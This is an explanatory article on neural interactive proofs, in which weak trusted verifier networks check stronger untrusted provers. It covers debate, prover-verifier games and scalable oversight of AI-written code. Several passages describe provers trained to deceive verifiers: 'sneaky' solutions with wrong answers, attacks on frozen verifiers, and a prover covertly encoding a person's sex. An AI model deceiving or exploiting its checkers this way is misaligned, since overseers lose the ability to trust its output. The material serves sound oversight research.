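# Neural interactive proofs: how a weak, trusted verifier can learn to check stronger, untrusted AI systems

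## Interactive proofs and the problem of checking a stronger AI system

In a neural interactive proof, a weak but trusted neural network (the verifier) exchanges messages with one or more stronger, untrusted networks (the provers), then accepts or rejects a claim. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) introduced the term, along with a general theory that covers earlier proposals such as debate between AI systems. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, both of Oxford, presented a purely theoretical version (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) at a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They posted the full paper, with experiments, in December 2024 and published it at the conference ICLR in 2025.

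In Hammond and Adam-Day's running example, a powerful model writes a program from a specification in ordinary language, and a weaker model, which could not have written the program, has to decide whether it meets the specification. They assume that nobody can practically translate the specification into the exact logical terms that standard formal verification tools need to prove that a program has a given property. Where the translation is practical, the verifier can run the tool and does not need to interact with another model. The assumption seems fair for a lot of everyday software. A request like "merge duplicate customer records but keep each customer's current address" leaves open what counts as a duplicate, and settling every such point in logic may take as much work as writing the program. Test cases help, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

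Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot check the work directly, or where doing so would be too expensive. The problem is already pressing in software development. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the AI company filed on October 26 to go public, reports that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line, according to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, who adds that the filing leaves "contribution" undefined. Models have begun to take over the reviewing as well. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reported. The company found that this reviewer would have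 stopped about one in three of the bugs that had caused past incidents on its claude.ai site. That result is useful, but it is little evidence of how the reviewer would handle code whose author is trying to get something past it. The theory of interactive proofs aims to bound the chance of error however the party being checked behaves.

### The graph protocol

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, wanted to widen the notion of a proof. A proof "written down in a book" has to answer every possible question in advance, because the reader cannot ask any. They proposed to study proofs that can be "explained in class", where the listener interrupts. In their model the prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier must work quickly and may toss coins. (The same paper introduced zero knowledge, the property of a proof that reveals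 nothing beyond the truth of the claim.)

The standard illustration came slightly later, in Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, first presented in 1986. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points, six lines and two lines at every point, but they are not isomorphic because no relabelling will connect the two triangles. This is easy to see with six points, but it can be very hard to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic when they have thousands of numbered points and are given only as lists of which points are joined.

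If two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can show it by writing down the relabelling, which the verifier then checks line by line. If they are not, there is no obvious document to hand over. Twenty points already allow more than two quintillion relabellings, and a proof would have to exclude them all. Whether a short written proof always exists was still unknown when Rao (2023), in *Lecture 16*, used the problem to introduce interactive proofs to students. With a conversation, though, the verifier can manage:

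1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and, depending on the result, picks one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs it was.
4. The verifier accepts if the answer matches the coin, and otherwise rejects.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, as claimed, the shuffled graph is isomorphic to exactly one of them. A powerful prover can work out which one, so it answers correctly every time.

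Now suppose the claim is false, so the second graph is only a relabelling of the first. Shuffling the second graph at random is then the same as applying a fixed relabelling to the first graph, followed by a uniformly random one. The combined relabelling is also uniformly random, so the prover receives a graph from exactly the same distribution whichever way the coin fell. Since the graph contains no information about the coin, a lying prover guesses correctly half the time, however much computing power it has.

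The verifier only tosses a coin, shuffles some labels and compares two bits, so it never has to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic, which it cannot do. It must keep the result of the toss secret, since a prover that could see it would always answer correctly. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 21*, traces the protocol to an example about the Impossible Whopper, a meatless burger. The idea is the same as in a blind tasting, where somebody who says that two things differ should be able to tell them apart without labels.

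Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same method on numbers. Their prover claims that a number *x* is not a square modulo *m*, meaning that no square leaves the same remainder as *x* when divided by *m*. The verifier secretly chooses either a random square or *x* times a random square, sends the result, and asks the prover which it chose. If *x* is a square, both kinds of message are random squares, so the prover can only guess.

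A lying prover has a one-in-two chance of passing one round, so the verifier repeats the test. With a new coin flip and a new shuffle each time, the prover's chance of passing twenty rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The chances multiply only if each guess is independent of the earlier ones. If the verifier reused its first coin flip and shuffle, a prover that guessed right once would be right all twenty times, so its chance would stay at one half. The rounds can also run in parallel. In the version that Goldreich and colleagues gave, the verifier sends all its shuffled graphs in one message and gets all the answers back in another.

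### Completeness, soundness and validity

Two numbers describe how well such a procedure works. The completeness error is the largest chance that the verifier rejects a true claim even when the prover makes the best possible case for it. The soundness error is the largest chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. In the graph protocol, the completeness error is zero, and the soundness error is 1/2 after one round and 1/2ᵏ after *k* rounds.

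Completeness requires only that some prover can argue successfully for each true claim, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including ones nobody has thought of. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the verifier therefore need not trust the prover, or even know what it is, as long as it can trust its own coin flips. Both errors are also measured on the worst input, so if the verifier did badly on a single pair of graphs, its error would be high even if it did well on every other pair.

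A prover and a verifier form a valid proof system if their completeness error and soundness error add up to less than 1. A verifier that ignored the prover and accepted every claim with probability *q* would have a completeness error of 1 − *q* and a soundness error of *q*, which add up to exactly 1. A sum below 1 therefore means that the conversation gives the verifier some information. The verifier accepts true claims more often than false ones, by a margin that holds on every input, and repetition can widen that margin however small it is.

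Textbook definitions such as those of Bun and Rao require the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3 when the claim is true and at most 1/3 when it is false. These thresholds are a convention. If the verifier runs such a protocol *k* times with fresh randomness and takes the majority result, Hoeffding's inequality bounds each error by e^(−*k*/18), so 250 runs bring both below one in a million. However, Goldreich and colleagues cite a proof that interactive protocols with no chance of accepting a false claim (a soundness error of zero) can establish nothing beyond what a written proof can.

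### How much a conversation can prove

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them or to check their solutions. Below, "quickly" means in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Four classes matter for what follows.

NP contains the problems in which every true claim has a short written proof that a checker can verify quickly without tossing coins. Graph isomorphism is in NP, with the relabelling as the proof. In MA, named after Merlin and Arthur, the prover (Merlin) also sends the verifier (Arthur) a single written message, but Arthur may toss coins while checking it and may err with small probability. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long and may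 take exponential time to check. Each class contains the one before. NEXP is provably larger than NP, and most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is too.

Asking questions takes a verifier beyond NP only if it also uses randomness. Rao explains that if the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can predict every question, so it could write out the whole conversation beforehand as an ordinary proof. Interaction and randomness together take the verifier much further. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP, the class of problems with an interactive proof, equals PSPACE.

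One half of that equation is fairly easy to prove. A machine with polynomial memory can work through every possible course of the conversation, reusing the same memory each time, and so compute how often the best possible prover would succeed. The surprising half is that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. Shamir built on a technique of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, which turns a claim about a logical formula into a claim about the sum of a polynomial over all settings of its variables to 0 or 1. The sum has exponentially many terms, so the verifier cannot add it up. Instead, it asks the prover to leave one variable free and send the resulting short polynomial. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random number for the variable and asks the prover to prove the value there in the same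 way. If the claimed total is false, the prover can pass the check only by sending a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree in at most *d* places, so a random choice from a very large range will almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim to prove, now with one variable fewer. Once no variables remain, the verifier can do the last calculation itself and detect the false claim.

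The theorem assumes a prover of unlimited power and a randomised verifier that runs in polynomial time. A trained network has limited power, so it may fail to defend a true claim, which weakens completeness. Soundness still holds because it applies to every prover, including limited ones, but it requires the verifier to follow the right procedure.

### Who commits first

Hammond and Adam-Day describe the exchange as a game in which the prover and the verifier each choose a strategy and have something to gain or lose. Two kinds of stable outcome are relevant. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will see it and respond in its own interest.

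An invented example shows how much the order can matter. A prover delivers a program and either works honestly or cheats. The verifier either inspects the program or trusts it. Inspection lowers the verifier's payoff by 1 and always finds cheating, in which case the prover loses 1. If the prover cheats and the verifier trusts the program, the prover gains 1 and the verifier loses 4. The prover gains nothing from honest work.

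| Who commits first | Verifier inspects | Prover cheats | Verifier's average loss | Prover's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (Nash) | half the time | a quarter of the time | 1 | 0 |
| Verifier | just over half the time | never | just over 1/2 | 0 |
| Prover | never | just under a quarter of the time | just under 1 | just under 1/4 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the prover were always honest, the verifier would stop inspecting, and then the prover would start to cheat. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. If the verifier can commit to inspecting slightly more than half of all programs, cheating loses money on average, so the prover stops cheating and the verifier's loss falls by almost half. The commitment must be binding, because a verifier facing an honest prover would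 rather skip the inspections. If the prover commits first instead, it can cheat just rarely enough that the verifier gains nothing by inspecting.

In a classical interactive proof, the verifier goes first. Its procedure is fixed and public, and soundness limits how well even the best possible reply to that procedure can do. The equivalent in a game is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. A Nash equilibrium guarantees less, since it requires the verifier's strategy to be good only against the strategy the prover is actually using.

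### A verifier that has to learn

In the graph protocol, a mathematician wrote the verifier's strategy and proved that it works. When both parties are neural networks, the verifier learns its strategy from labelled examples, such as programs marked as meeting or not meeting their specifications. Training adjusts the network's weights, which determine what the verifier asks, when it stops and how it decides. The prover also learns, and what it learns depends on what the rules of the game reward.

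This makes each part of the classical guarantee harder to secure. Training normally lowers the average error over the examples, whereas soundness limits the error on even the worst input. A verifier that judges 99% of programs correctly is of little use against a prover that can choose its programs from the other 1%. The verifier also meets only the provers that arise during training, so a low error rate at the end may just mean that none of them was good at deceiving it. Repetition also helps less. It reduces errors caused by unlucky coin flips, but if the network has a blind spot for a certain kind of bug, a prover can exploit it in all twenty rounds.

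For graphs, a good line of questioning exists and is simple enough that a network might find it. There is no known equivalent of the shuffled graph for checking code against a specification in ordinary language. Such a question would be one that a prover can answer reliably when the program is right but can only guess at when the program is wrong. The verifier therefore has to learn what to ask from the examples.

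## How debate and earlier prover-verifier games fit into one framework

The questions a verifier can learn to ask depend on the rules of the exchange. Researchers proposed several sets of rules before 2024, and Hammond and Adam-Day describe them all as versions of a single game.

### The general game

The game has one or more provers and one or more verifiers, who communicate over channels. A channel is a group of agents who can read each other's messages. An agent sees only the channels it belongs to, so a verifier can, for example, question two provers separately. The game also specifies who may send a message on which channel at each step, and this choice can be random. Messages are unsigned, so in a group of three a reader cannot tell which of the other two wrote one. Play starts when every agent sees the same randomly drawn input, such as a specification with a program, and ends when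 one verifier accepts or rejects. Each agent has a loss, a number that depends on everyone's strategies and that the agent tries to minimize.

Such an exchange counts as a prover-verifier game if it meets four conditions:

1. The deciding verifier's loss falls exactly when its verdict becomes more likely to be right.
2. The verifiers cannot solve the task alone. If the provers sent random messages, even the best verifiers would do much worse than they could with help.
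3. Any of the provers could solve the task if it gave the verdict itself.
4. The agents' interests are not fully aligned, so some change of strategies would benefit a verifier without benefiting a prover.

The third condition is stronger than it seems. In the code example, it requires that the prover can tell whether a program meets its specification, so the game does not cover a model that writes a bug without noticing. The fourth condition is mild, since a prover that always prefers the verifier to accept satisfies it.

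Three earlier protocols fit this description. In the table, P stands for probability and E for the average over inputs and messages.

| | adp | debate | mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provers | one | two rivals | one helpful, one unhelpful |
| Order of messages | the prover sends one message, then the verifier decides | the provers state their answers and argue in turn, then the verifier picks a winner | a randomly chosen prover shows one feature of the input, then the verifier names a class or answers "don't know" |
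| Provers' losses | −E[log P(accept)] | −P(own answer wins) | helpful: −E[log P(right class)]; unhelpful: E[log(P(right class) + P(don't know))] |
| Verifier's loss | −E[log P(true label)] | −P(winning answer is true) | (1 − γ) × the helpful prover's loss − γ × the unhelpful prover's loss |

### One message: adp

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest of the three. Its prover always tries to make the verifier accept, so it helps when the claim is true and misleads when it is false. Both agents have a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the verifier gave to the outcome being scored. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Strictly speaking, using this loss breaks the first condition above, because a verifier can sometimes lower it while becoming slightly less accurate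 on average.

Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and in when the input becomes known. The equilibria are exactly the reliable protocols in only two of them, and in both the verifier commits before it sees the input. A verifier that saw the input first could commit to always giving the correct answer for that input, without checking anything. Under this loss, a prover that commits first does best by sending messages that reveal nothing about the truth. If both choose at the same time, every reliable protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but the verifier can also ignore the prover in equilibrium.

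Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images, ten squares by ten, each containing one red or blue plus sign. The verifier had to name the colour but could look at only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still rejected every false claim from the improved prover and 99% of those backed by optimised messages. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper calls these figures both precision and specificity, but the numbers fit only specificity, the share of false claims rejected.) The test shows why the prover must have a reason to mislead during training. The task is very easy, though, because a verifier that looks in the right place can see the answer.

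### Two rivals: debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two agents to argue before a human judge. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

They argue that debate is powerful because a dispute can follow a single line through a huge number of possible arguments. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the stated or implied count for at least one half is wrong too, so the opponent points to that half and asks for it to be split again. The range halves each time until the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether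 that number is prime without ever counting the primes. With perfect debaters and a polynomial-time judge, debates of this kind can settle any question in PSPACE.

In the paper's much simpler experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

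Part of that gain comes from narrowing the judge's choice to two digits. When the judge chose among all ten, as it had with random pixels, its accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The players found their moves by searching with full access to the judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether networks would learn to debate well. Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people, in which two debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They report that lying was extremely difficult, but the games were informal.

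Unlike a pixel, an argument can be false and hard to refute. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, describe a problem that other researchers found in 2020. A dishonest debater can make a wrong argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short reply.

### A helpful and an unhelpful prover: mac

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, wanted a classifier whose stated reasons are its real ones. The verifier, Arthur, sees only a small part of the input, such as a few pixels. Either Merlin or Morgana chooses this part, and Arthur does not know which of them chose it. Merlin wants Arthur to give the right answer, and Morgana wants him to give a wrong one. The number γ in the table sets how much weight Arthur gives to not being fooled.

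Their example is a set of pictures of boats and islands, all showing both sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Arthur would classify every picture correctly, but the features would explain nothing. Morgana can exploit the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat.

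Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records. They trained a classifier to accept only men, while penalising Merlin for revealing a person's sex. When Arthur's loss ignored Morgana (γ = 0), Merlin encoded the person's sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. With γ at 0.67, Merlin went back to showing sex openly. A heavier penalty stopped that, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the classifier no longer discriminated. The result depends on the available features. Wäldchen and colleagues had removed marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex and which Merlin could otherwise have used.

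Every agent in the general game sees the whole input, whereas Arthur sees only a feature and the judge in the digit experiment saw only a few pixels. These last two verifiers are weak because they lack information. A verifier of code sees the whole program but may still be unable to work out what it does.

### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied a gap in ability of this kind in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they rewarded a language model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable, although the answers were still right. People checking these solutions became slower and less accurate.

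Their remedy was to train the model against a much smaller verifier, typically with a thousandth of its computing power in pretraining. A prompt told the prover to be either "helpful" and solve the problem correctly, or "sneaky" and write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Training ran in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
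2. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning, in both roles. A solution that scores above average earns its score if it fits the role and loses that amount if it does not. Any solution below average gets a fixed penalty.
3. Both models return to their starting weights, and the new prover's solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round.

The prover and the verifier trained on separate halves of the problems. The only labels were the correct final answers, so nobody had to mark individual steps.

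To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to deceive the finished verifiers, using three rewards. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round. These results show that deception became harder, which is weaker than soundness, and Kirchner and colleagues say their attacks were far from complete. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Poorly chosen training settings may explain some of this.

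They also asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each. Over 15,983 judgements, people became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. This is the most interesting result in the paper, because the training had used no human judgement.

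The related finding that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is much less certain. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. The pilot also used a short time limit in place of a real gap in ability, since most adults could check these problems given a few minutes.

Training for clear solutions produced lower accuracy than training only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover improved over the rounds but never caught up. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

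Hammond and Adam-Day class this method as adp, since the prover sends one message and the verifier then decides. The label fits the order of messages, but one thing it leaves out is the pair of roles, which makes the method resemble mac. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version without roles, in which the prover was rewarded with the verifier's score, as in adp. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but people judged the solutions no better than before, though this result also comes from the flawed pilot.

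The other omission is that the prover writes the solution being judged. In adp, the claim is true or false before the prover acts, but here the prover determines the claim, so a helpful prover has to solve the problem as well as explain the solution. Kirchner and colleagues include this in their definition of completeness, which requires a correct solution to every problem.

Kim and Lee argue that this combination causes the tax. A model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the rest. They therefore train one model, the solver, only to get answers right, and then train a second to rewrite the solver's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested such a split. In Kim and Lee's test on school maths, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3%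 for a single prover trained in roughly Kirchner's way.

The split preserves accuracy, but it is less clear whether it makes solutions more legible. Kim and Lee did not test legibility with people and report only that the rewritten solutions looked shorter and better structured. They also note that their single prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of its poor score.

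### Why adp is weak

Anil and colleagues proved that equilibria correspond to reliable protocols, but their result assumes that some deterministic verifier makes no errors. The soundness error is therefore zero, which limits the protocol to claims in NP.

Hammond and Adam-Day drop the assumption. They state that being a verifier-led equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for being a valid proof system. In their example, the inputs are the numbers 0 to 3, and the claim is that the input is odd. Inputs 0, 1 and 2 each have probability *a*, which is less than 1/3, and input 3 has the remaining probability. The verifier bases its decision only on the message. It accepts 0 with probability 3/8, 1 always, 2 with probability 5/8, and 3 never.

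The prover has just three strategies. It can send the remainder when the input is divided by 2, it can send the input itself but replace 3 with 1, or it can always send the input itself. The last makes the verifier reject the true claim about 3, so only the first two matter here:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | no | yes | no | yes |
| Message if the prover sends the remainder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
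| Chance of acceptance | 3/8 | 1 | 3/8 | 1 |
| Message if the prover replaces only 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of acceptance | 3/8 | 1 | 5/8 | 1 |

A prover that sends the remainder forms a valid proof system with this verifier. The verifier always accepts true claims, so the completeness error is 0. The soundness error is 5/8, because no available strategy gets a false claim accepted more often than that. The two add up to less than 1. (This depends on the short list of strategies, since a prover that could send 1 on a false input would always succeed.)

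The pair is still not an equilibrium. True claims add nothing to the prover's loss, because log 1 is 0. Inputs 0 and 2 each add *a* log(8/3), for a total of *a* log(64/9). If the prover sends 2 instead of 0 on input 2, that input adds only *a* log(8/5), and the total falls to *a* log(64/15). The prover gains by switching even though the system was already valid, because adp measures average loss, while validity depends on the worst case.

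Hammond and Adam-Day use the same game to argue that an equilibrium can be invalid, but this half of their proof does not work with these strategies. The verifier's best commitment is to accept messages 0 and 2 half the time each. This gives errors of 0 and 1/2, so the system is valid.

A simpler case, with no messages, shows how average scoring could still lead a verifier to an invalid result. Suppose that 90% of inputs are false claims, of two equally common kinds, and the other 10% are a mixture of true and false claims. The verifier can choose at random among three rules. Rule A is wrong only about the first common kind, rule B only about the second, and rule C only about the rare 10%. Using A and B equally often gives a completeness error of 0 and a soundness error of 1/2, which is valid. But the verifier gets the lowest average log loss by using C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each.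 It then does well on the common inputs but is wrong about the rare ones 80% of the time, whether they are true or false, so the two errors add up to 1.6 and the result is invalid. Hammond and Adam-Day's protocols avoid this problem by scoring each agent on the worst case.

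## The new protocols and what is proved about them

### nip: repeated questions, scored on the worst case

The basic new protocol, nip, has one prover and one verifier that take turns sending messages. The verifier can base each question on the answers it has received, and it ends the exchange by accepting or rejecting.

Let C be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and S its highest error rate on any false claim, both against the current prover. Hammond and Adam-Day give the verifier a loss of C + S and the prover a loss of C − S, so the prover does best when the verifier accepts every claim, true or false, as in adp. However, only the true claim and the false claim with the highest error rates affect these losses. A prover that defends 99% of true claims perfectly still has C = 1 if it always fails on one of the others, and it needs only one false claim that the verifier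 always accepts to make S = 1.

An invented example with no messages shows the difference this makes. It has three possible inputs, and the verifier chooses at random among three rules, each wrong about exactly one input.

| | True claim | Common false claim | Rare false claim | C + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the input occurs | 1% | 98% | 1% | |
| Error rate with the lowest average log loss | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
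| Error rate with the lowest nip loss | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Average log loss again gives an invalid result. The verifier never uses the rule that fails on the common input, and it accepts the true claim and the rare false one equally often. Under the nip loss, the verifier never uses the rule that fails on the true claim. The two false claims share a single term, S, which is lowest when the verifier is wrong about each half the time.

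The valid verifier is right only 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 99% for the invalid one. But repetition can make the valid verifier's errors on false claims as rare as in the graph protocol, while it still always accepts the true claim. Repetition cannot help the invalid verifier distinguish two inputs that it treats identically.

### Valid systems as equilibria

Hammond and Adam-Day state in Theorem 8 that, for any task with a valid proof system, the valid systems are exactly the approximate verifier-led Stackelberg equilibria of nip.

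One half of the proof starts from a valid system and supposes that the prover could lower its loss by at least its tolerance, which is the amount by which an approximate equilibrium lets it fall short of its best reply. Soundness limits how high any prover can push S, so the gain must come from C. The original total error, C + S, would then exceed the new one by at least the tolerance. Hammond and Adam-Day set the tolerance at 1 minus the smallest total error that any valid system achieves, so the original total would be at least 1, and the system would not have been valid. The other half starts from an equilibrium and considers the most deceptive of the prover's near-best replies. If the total error against that reply were 1 or more, the verifier could gain more than its own tolerance by switching strategy, so the starting point would not have been an equilibrium.

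These tolerances are very loose. If the best system has a total error of 0.02, the prover's tolerance is 0.98, on a loss that ranges only from −1 to 1. A prover could fail to defend some true claim 97% of the time and still count as replying well. The verifier's tolerance likewise allows any total error below 1. The theorem shows that nip's losses, unlike adp's, measure the right quantity, but an approximate equilibrium may be barely better than guessing.

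The first half of the proof also has a gap. It assumes that no prover can cause more error on false claims than the given prover does. But an honest prover that admits when a program is broken may cause no such errors, even if a lying prover could fool the same verifier half the time. Switching to lying would then lower the prover's loss by 1/2. The theorem may still hold because the tolerance is so wide, but the proof as written does not cover this case.

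### Reaching the worst case

The losses in nip depend on the hardest inputs, which may not be among the training examples. Hammond and Adam-Day offer two ways to deal with this.

Proposition 9 gives two conditions under which minimizing average error also bounds worst-case error. First, the hardest example in a large dataset must be nearly as hard as the hardest possible input, whatever strategies the agents use. Second, the strategy with the lowest average error must have a worst error on the dataset within some margin, ρ, of the lowest possible. Then, with high probability, the trained strategy's worst-case error over all inputs is at most slightly more than ρ above the lowest achievable.

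Both conditions are hard to meet. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the first holds if similar inputs have similar error rates and the examples reach every small region of the input space. By their formula, a 99% chance of reaching all of a million equally likely regions takes about 18 million examples. The assumption about similar inputs also suits code poorly, because changing one character can break a program. For the second condition, the margin they derive is small only if very hard inputs are common. If a trained verifier errs on 1% of inputs and judges the rest perfectly, ρ is at least 99% of the verifier's worst-case error, so the proposition guarantees almost nothing. Hammond and Adam-Day say that the proposition only indicates the kind of conditions needed.

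Their other route adds an adversary, which picks one true claim and one false claim to make the verifier err as often as possible. The prover and the verifier receive losses only on those two inputs. Since the adversary's best choice is the hardest input of each kind, this game has the same approximate equilibria as nip, provided the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last (Proposition 10). The adversary must be able to produce any input and label its claim correctly as true or false. With code, it could insert a bug into a working program, but correctly labelling an arbitrary program would often be hard.

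### mnip: questioning two provers separately

*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) recounts that the researchers who introduced proofs with two provers compared the provers to suspects trying to cover up a crime. In mnip, both provers have the loss C − S. They can agree on a plan beforehand, including a shared list of random numbers, but cannot talk to each other while the verifier questions them.

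A single prover can adapt each answer to everything the verifier has asked so far, but a second prover that receives only one question has no access to what the first was asked. To stay consistent, the two must agree in advance on a fixed answer to every possible question. Together these answers are like a written proof that is too long to read but that the verifier can test at random places. A polynomial-time verifier can therefore check even an exponentially long computation.

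With language models, both provers can be the same model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, suggest running several copies of one model or removing the earlier messages from its context. Copies will tend to say the same things, but the protocol already allows for provers that have agreed on what to say.

Theorem 11 extends the result for nip to two provers. The valid systems are the approximate verifier-led equilibria in which the provers may coordinate through their shared random numbers. Because the provers have the same loss, the proof treats them as a single player and otherwise repeats the argument for nip, with the same loose tolerances.

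### zk-nip: proving without teaching

The formal test for whether a proof is zero-knowledge uses a simulator, which is no more powerful than the verifier and generates transcripts meant to match real ones, without access to the prover. If the simulator succeeds, the verifier could have produced the conversation by itself and so gained nothing from it. The leak is the largest difference, over all sets of transcripts, between the probability that a real conversation falls in the set and the probability that a simulated one does.

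In the graph protocol, a simulator can imitate an honest verifier's conversation perfectly. It tosses the coin, shuffles the chosen graph and writes down the coin's result as the prover's answer. But a dishonest verifier could send a third graph found elsewhere and learn which of the two original graphs it matches. The definition therefore covers every possible verifier.

Hammond and Adam-Day build this test into zk-nip by adding two players. A dishonest verifier tries to draw out conversations that the simulator cannot imitate, and the simulator tries to imitate them. Both know whether the claim is true, so only knowledge beyond that counts as a leak. Adding the same two players to mnip gives zk-mnip.

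The prover first minimises its nip loss, and then chooses the strategy that leaks least among those that do so equally well. Without this strict order, it could avoid leaking anything by sending the same message every time, which would prove nothing.

Theorem 12 states that an approximate equilibrium of zk-nip, with the honest verifier committing first and the prover second, is a valid zero-knowledge system. The converse does not hold, because equilibrium requires more than zero knowledge does. Zk-nip also penalises leaks on false claims, while the standard definition limits them only on true ones. Equilibrium also requires the dishonest verifier and the simulator to play perfectly, but a system can be zero-knowledge however badly they play.

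The reason for secrecy is that many AI systems may one day query one another. A developer may not want others to copy a model by collecting its answers, and some answers could reveal private information or give another system dangerous capabilities. But secrecy also hinders oversight, because a verifier that learns only that a program is faulty cannot tell its developers where the fault is.

### Comparing the seven protocols

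Hammond and Adam-Day compare their four protocols with the three earlier ones. T is a variable number of rounds, and the verifiers in the last two rows include the dishonest verifier and the simulator.

| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Complexity class | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adp | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP | no |
| debate | 2 | 1 | T | PSPACE | no |
| mac | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA | no |
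| nip | 1 | 1 | T | PSPACE | no |
| mnip | 2 | 1 | T | NEXP | no |
| zk-nip | 1 | 3 | T | PSPACE | yes |
| zk-mnip | 2 | 3 | T | NEXP | yes |

The classes are defined for the ideal, unbounded provers of complexity theory. They do not show which strategies a network will learn, so mnip's larger class is no reason to expect that training with it will work better.

The table also leaves out a difference between nip and debate. Both reach PSPACE for tasks with an exact mathematical definition, but some steps of a task may depend on human judgement, such as deciding what counts as a duplicate customer record. Theorists model the person as an oracle, which answers questions but can't be inspected. The proof that IP equals PSPACE evaluates a polynomial at random numbers, and a person can't judge a case in which some yes-or-no detail has the value 4,718. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that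 the theorem is false once a computation may consult an arbitrary oracle. Debate keeps its power because the debaters narrow their dispute to a single question that the judge can answer directly. This gives debate an advantage for checking code against a specification in ordinary language.

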